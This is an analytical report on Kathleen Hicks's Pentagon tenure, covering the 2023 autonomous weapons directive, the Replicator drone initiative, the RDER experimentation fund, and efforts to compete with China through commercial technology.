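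Still, although the reply explains why the term is flexible, it doesn't give an outsider any way to tell when a weapon fails to meet it. The more detailed rules help somewhat, because they set requirements that a developer could fail to meet. Operators must be able to understand what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off, and the system must end an attack or ask for instructions if it cannot stay within the limits its commander intended.

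The critics have a stronger case on secrecy and waivers. The Harvard clinic objects that high-level officials can still waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is slightly looser than the 2012 wording because it drops the word "operational". The public also has no list of the weapons that have passed, failed or skipped the review. Congress has since required the department to give it more information. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, the department must tell the defence committees when it changes the directive. The following year's act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

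Human Rights Watch also raises concerns about exports. The directive allows sales of autonomous weapons abroad under existing procedures, and the United States no longer has exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. Hicks did not change that part of the policy.

She publicly defended the overall approach, saying the revision would help the department stay at the cutting edge of safety as well as of new weapons. In November 2023, presenting the department's new AI strategy, she said that under its policy there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". That is accurate if read carefully, but the directive allows a commander to be responsible for an attack without having chosen the target.

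Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Biden administration preferred a nonbinding political declaration on responsible military AI. The State Department launched the declaration in February 2023, and more than 50 countries later endorsed it.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a department initiative to field attritable autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. She argued that China's main military advantage was mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people, and that the United States would answer with machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". This was a much firmer position than her answer on page 38, where she had promised only to study the balance between cheap and expensive systems.

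Under Replicator, Hicks and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs used their authority to pick systems the services were already developing, find money to buy more of them sooner, and remove bureaucratic obstacles. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology firms, ran much of the effort. Replicator was not a programme of record and began without its own budget. The department put together about $500 million for fiscal year 2024, well under a thousandth of its yearly budget, and asked for a similar amount for 2025.

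Hicks kept some of the chosen systems secret, so that China could not prepare for them. The ones she made public included:

- the Switchblade 600, a small missile made by AeroVironment that circles over an area until its operator picks a target
- Anduril's Altius-600, a drone launched from a tube, which can carry sensors or a warhead
- two small reconnaissance drones for the Army, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works
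- uncrewed boats that can intercept other vessels
- software to let drones from different companies communicate and work as a group

A person normally selects the target for the Switchblade, the first system she named, so it is hardly the autonomous weapon that critics fear. The software was more ambitious, because without it a thousand drones might need about a thousand operators.

Deliveries began in May 2024, and Hicks said later that year that the initiative was on track. She left office in January 2025, seven months before the August deadline. By the deadline, the department had received hundreds of systems, according to public accounts, rather than the thousands she had promised. The exact number and the precise target are secret, but the department has not shown that it met the goal.

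The *Wall Street Journal* reported several reasons in September 2025. Some of the systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the quantities required. A few had been little more than concepts when officials chose them. The department also had trouble finding software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California that summer, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it.

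Replicator's design caused part of the trouble. Its two-year schedule allowed time for little more than buying additional units of products already in production. It had enough money for a few thousand cheap drones, but its planners also chose more expensive missiles and unfinished boats. The change of administration may have slowed the last few months, though it cannot explain the unreliable boats or missing software.

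Hicks's supporters argue that the real aim was to show that the Pentagon could choose and buy new technology in months. She did better on that measure, since the first systems reached troops nine months after her speech, which is very fast for the Pentagon. But she had publicly set her own target of thousands of systems by a specific date, and the department missed it by a wide margin.

In September 2024, Austin gave Replicator a second task, protecting military bases from small drones. A new counter-drone task force took over that work in the second half of 2025.

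### What the next administration kept and changed

The Trump administration dropped the name of Hicks's Replicator programme but expanded its core idea, fielding large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, to a scale she never proposed. A new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under US Special Operations Command, took over the original effort in 2025. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress for more than $50 billion for the group, most of it through a separate spending bill. In July 2025 Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones as consumable supplies, like ammunition, and let lower-ranking commanders buy them. A separate Drone Dominance Program, worth about $1 billion, aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027.

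Her 2023 directive on autonomous weapons was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing the safeguards in its new agreement to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. But in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to about 45 staff, roughly half its previous size. Under the directive, that office sets the standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions and judges whether the largest programmes meet them.

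Hegseth has also redefined "responsible AI." In his January 2026 AI strategy, he rejected what he called "utopian idealism" and ordered officials to add a clause permitting "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In response, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and it sued.

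That dispute showed the weakness of Hicks's approach. Her principles and directive are internal policy, which a later secretary or deputy can rewrite. By law they must tell Congress about a change to the directive, but they do not need its consent.

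## How did she propose to compete with China in technology, and how far did it work?

Hicks wanted the Pentagon to turn American commercial technology into working military equipment faster than China's state-led system could. She built up several offices for this purpose, and two of the most important outlasted her tenure. But five months after she left, the next administration moved to cancel the experimentation fund that most resembled the method she had described at her hearing.

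### China as the measure

In her opening statement, Hicks called China "the pacing challenge of our time" (page 19 of the transcript). When Senator Rick Scott of Florida asked what that meant, she said that the pacing challenge shows the department "where the bar is", and that China sets the bar in most areas of military capability (pages 103 and 104). The term is therefore a planning standard. A planner using it asks whether a new missile defence would stop Chinese missiles, even if a cheaper one would stop Iran's. Hicks told Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia that Russia still set the pace in a few areas, particularly "the strategic realm", which usually means nuclear forces.

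Hicks also said that war with China was neither desirable nor inevitable, though she agreed with Senator Wicker that it was not inconceivable (page 29). She wanted the two countries to pursue "confidence-building measures" to help prevent war (page 74). She gave no examples, but such measures typically include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises.

The Biden administration adopted her term in its 2022 defence strategy. Confidence-building went less well. China cut off several military channels in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only in November 2023. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The strategy Hegseth issued in January 2026 ranks defending the US homeland above deterring China.

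### Private industry against civil-military fusion

China's policy of civil-military fusion joins civilian and military industries under state direction, so a university laboratory or a drone maker also serves the armed forces. Hicks told Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that the United States could outcompete this model through partnerships with companies, universities and the national laboratories (page 98). She argued that China's approach does not take full advantage of a vibrant private sector. Earlier she had told Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut that having many different good ideas gave the United States an advantage over authoritarian states (page 43).

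Her claim came with the condition that the United States had to "tap into" its private sector. Her own evidence suggested that the Pentagon was not doing this well. She told Senator King that very few non-traditional suppliers were entering defence work (pages 78 and 79), and she wrote that efforts to bring in innovative firms had not yet made the industrial base dynamic enough (page 36 of the written answers). Blumenthal said that the number of suppliers to the submarine programme had fallen from about 17,000 to 5,000 in roughly two decades. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina complained that a request for bids on a new handgun ran to more than 600 pages.

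None of this refutes her, because she was describing what the country could do. But she left out an advantage of the Chinese system. China's government can order a company to cooperate even if the work is unattractive, while an American software firm can sell to someone else.

Hicks thought that "other transaction" agreements had helped with part of the problem. These faster contracts avoid many of the usual procurement rules, and Congress intended them partly to attract companies new to defence. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's commitments under such agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024. That total doesn't show how much of the money reaches new firms, and earlier audits found that the Pentagon's data gave it only a limited view of how far non-traditional contractors were taking part.

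### From a concept to a purchase

Hicks explained her method across her answers to several senators. It starts with a *joint concept*, an account of how the services would fight together. For example, a concept for a war in the western Pacific might call for small units scattered across islands, passing targets to one another. Planners would then know to look for a targeting system that a small unit can carry. Next, officials would use field experiments and exercises to persuade Congress to buy the system, as she had recommended to Heinrich (pages 26, 63 and 85 of the transcript).

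She told Tillis that the link between concepts and equipment had been weak for some time. In writing, she promised to use better engineering analysis and more prototyping and experiments to help more technologies cross the "valley of death", the gap between prototype and purchase (page 42), but she did not say how many more.

The method threatens a service whose favourite programme does badly in the experiments, so Hicks also wanted to change the services' incentives. She said a service that gives up ships or aircraft often believes it will lose out overall, because the services judge success by their share of the budget. She proposed promoting officers and civilians who put the joint force's needs first. She also wanted to keep funding services that offered good ideas, even ideas that went against their own interests (page 36).

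Her other remedy was to rethink "new starts", especially for software (page 85). Congress helped a little with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024, which let the department begin up to $100 million a year of urgent development work before the normal budget process caught up. That is a tiny share of a research budget well over $100 billion.

The last step, persuading Congress, was always the weakest, because even a successful experiment would not change the interests of a member whose district would lose an air base. Senator Reed had warned that members' own interests could stop the department from retiring old systems (page 15).

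### Protecting technology without losing talent

The committee asked how the United States could attract foreign science students while protecting its inventions. Hicks pointed out that the country has less than five per cent of the world's population, so most of the best scientists will be born elsewhere. She promised a "balanced approach" that would not drive top researchers to other countries (pages 58 and 59). But she also supported vetting and monitoring foreign students who worked on US defence programmes (page 44). She didn't say what the department should do when these aims conflict, and immigration policy is mostly outside its control.

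She was more definite about companies and promised to implement and enforce higher cybersecurity standards across the defence industry. The department revised its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors in 2021, finished the main rule in October 2024, and began writing the requirements into contracts in November 2025. The scheme addresses a weakness, since hackers often reach a large contractor through a small supplier, but it also adds to the paperwork that King said was driving small firms away.

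### "Getting to Less" and the size of the budget

New technology competes with the existing force for money. In "Getting to Less", her 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Hicks argued that radical cuts would require dangerous changes in strategy, but that the Pentagon could save money if leaders made unpopular choices and asked the armed forces to do less. The article appeared in an issue about whether the United States should retrench. Hicks discussed the issue with two other contributors at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs March/April Issue Launch* (2020).

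The savings depended on initial investments, which she said included AI and robotics, cyber defence, buy-outs and recruiting bonuses (page 19 of her answers). She did not explain how AI would save money or estimate how much. Presumably it would do work that the department now pays people to do.

A critic in Newsweek (2021) contrasted the article with her commission's call for a growing budget and asked whether she had changed her mind. The two positions are compatible, because the commission was estimating the cost of the 2018 strategy, while she proposed a less demanding strategy in the article. But she had not yet said which missions the military should give up.

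Senator Warren asked whether the country could lower the total without sacrificing security. Hicks first replied that the focus on the total obscured a more important conversation about what the military should do. When Warren pressed her, Hicks said yes, provided that Congress, the administration and industry worked together and accepted decisions that "may incur risk" (page 90). She added that the biggest difficulty would be balancing readiness for today's threats against preparation for the future (page 91).

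Brookings' *The right way to streamline the US defense budget* reported that Hicks agreed with Warren that the country had overinvested in defence. The transcript doesn't support this. Hicks said she understood why the pandemic called national priorities into question, then said the country could afford the defence it needed.

While she was in office, the department's budget request rose from $715 billion for fiscal year 2022 to about $850 billion for 2025, although inflation accounts for much of the increase. Its stated request for AI grew faster, from $874 million to $1.8 billion. Congress resisted some of the hard choices, as she had expected. In her first budget, for instance, the department asked to retire 42 ageing A-10 attack aircraft, and Congress refused.

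### The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve

The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER) was the closest the Pentagon came to applying her whole method. The department created it in 2021 because General John Hyten, then Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, worried that the services were overlooking the needs of the combatant commands, according to Defense News' *Pentagon chief technologist argues case for rapid experimentation fund* (2024). The committee had asked Hicks about a similar idea, reserving money for joint priorities at the start of the budget process, and she had promised to consider it (page 21 of the written answers).

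Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, ran the programme. Her office looked for fairly mature technology that several commands or services needed, and tested it for up to two years. The office's web page *Mission Capabilities Industry Engagement Technical Exchange Meeting* describes the aim as building "a body of evidence" for using a system or developing it further. Successful projects went to the Deputy's Management Action Group, the budget forum Hicks co-chaired, which decided whether to fund production.

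For the first round, Shyu's office chose 32 projects from more than 200 ideas and asked for $358 million. Congress granted $272 million, so the office cut the list to 23. The money arrived in March 2023, five months into the fiscal year.

By August 2024, nine of the 23 projects had moved on to a military service or another user, and another 11 were awaiting review by senior leaders. Only five of the nine had dedicated funding. Most of the nine are secret. The best public example is the Family of Integrated Targeting Cells, which combines information from several sensors. The Marine Corps was buying it, and the Pentagon said the programme had taken five years off the schedule.

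That summer, the Senate's defence appropriators wrote that the programme had "not resulted in accelerated fielding outcomes", and proposed moving some of its money elsewhere. Shyu blamed Congress for delays and cuts, saying she had received less than half of what she asked for, but Congress had granted about three-quarters of the request for the first round. By then the department had also reduced its own request, asking for $450 million for fiscal year 2025, significantly less than the year before, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon wants $450M for RDER tech experiments in fiscal 2025* (2024).

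Hicks defended the programme in a speech that August. She said it brought "rigor to our discernment of what is and isn't ready to scale", and that the department needed Congress's help to turn experiments into equipment. According to Defense News, she also said officials had held nearly 40 meetings with lawmakers and their staff about Replicator, her drone initiative, and could not do that for every project. This was a serious problem for her method, because every successful experiment ends with a request to Congress.

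The final count for the first round looks much better. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) lists 19 of the 23 projects, or 83 per cent, as having made the transition. But the figure comes from the research office, which defines success generously. A project counts as a failure if it "failed to meet technical objectives or inform a military department program", so one that merely informed a programme might count as a success. Two other prototyping programmes run by the same office had rates of 83 and 87 per cent that year, which suggests that RDER was no better at this step. The count also doesn't show how many systems the services bought. The programme's cost is unclear too, since GAO lists only $24.8 million for fiscal year 2023, probably because it counted a narrower part of the spending.

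Navy officials told GAO that the research office chose projects that did not always match Navy priorities. Army officials said they first understood the funding to be "free money" on top of their research budget, but learned in fiscal year 2024 that the department would offset it with cuts to the rest of that budget. A service that offered a good idea could therefore lose money elsewhere, which Hicks had wanted to avoid.

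In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending the programme to reduce "defense innovation redundancy", according to a budget document quoted in Maher (2025), *Pentagon terminates RDER program, military services assuming responsibility in FY-25*. Maher reported that the services would take over its key elements, though Hyten had wanted the fund because the services were neglecting joint needs. The research office planned to finish existing projects but start no new ones.

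Some of those projects are still moving towards purchase. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon officials tout rapid experimentation at courtyard showcase* (2025) described one of them, Vanilla, a drone that can fly for very long periods. Its maker said that feedback from military users had improved the design and that the programme had opened a path to formal purchase. But in July 2025 the drone was still awaiting reviews due to finish in 2026, and its maker was expanding production with money from a separate fund that Congress had set up to help small firms get from development to purchase.

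The research chief cannot make the services pay for joint technology. Her office told GAO's auditors that it usually had less than two weeks to review the services' research budgets, and saw only the main totals. The Joint Fires Network, which Hicks had named as a priority of the combatant commands, lacked investment from the services, and it was unclear which service would lead it. GAO recommended that Congress consider giving the office power to certify the services' budgets.

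### Offices for commercial technology

In her written answers, Hicks promised to "better connect and build on" the department's scattered innovation efforts, including the Defense Innovation Unit (page 42). In 2021 she set up an Innovation Steering Group to coordinate them. She later led a version of it with the Vice Chairman and used it to oversee Replicator. There is little public evidence of what else it achieved. Hegseth abolished it in January 2026, when he made the research chief the department's sole chief technology officer.

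The Defense Innovation Unit, founded in Silicon Valley in 2015, helps the military buy technology from commercial firms. In April 2023 Austin took it out of the research office and had its director report directly to him. Congress then wrote that reporting line into law and gave the unit nearly $1 billion for fiscal year 2024, several times its previous budget. In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that the unit still lacked the performance goals and measures it needed to judge its progress. Hegseth kept the unit in his reorganisation, but the research chief now oversees its work.

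Austin created the Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022 to help companies get investment. A firm that makes specialised materials may need a factory years before it has many customers, and private investors often prefer software, which pays off sooner. Congress gave the office power to lend in the 2024 authorisation act, and in September 2024 the office invited applications for almost $1 billion in loans. It had made no direct loans when Hicks left. In August 2025 it made its first, lending MP Materials $150 million to expand its processing of rare earths, metals for which the United States depends heavily on China. By then Congress had provided enough money to support up to $100 billion in lending, far more than the office had under Hicks.
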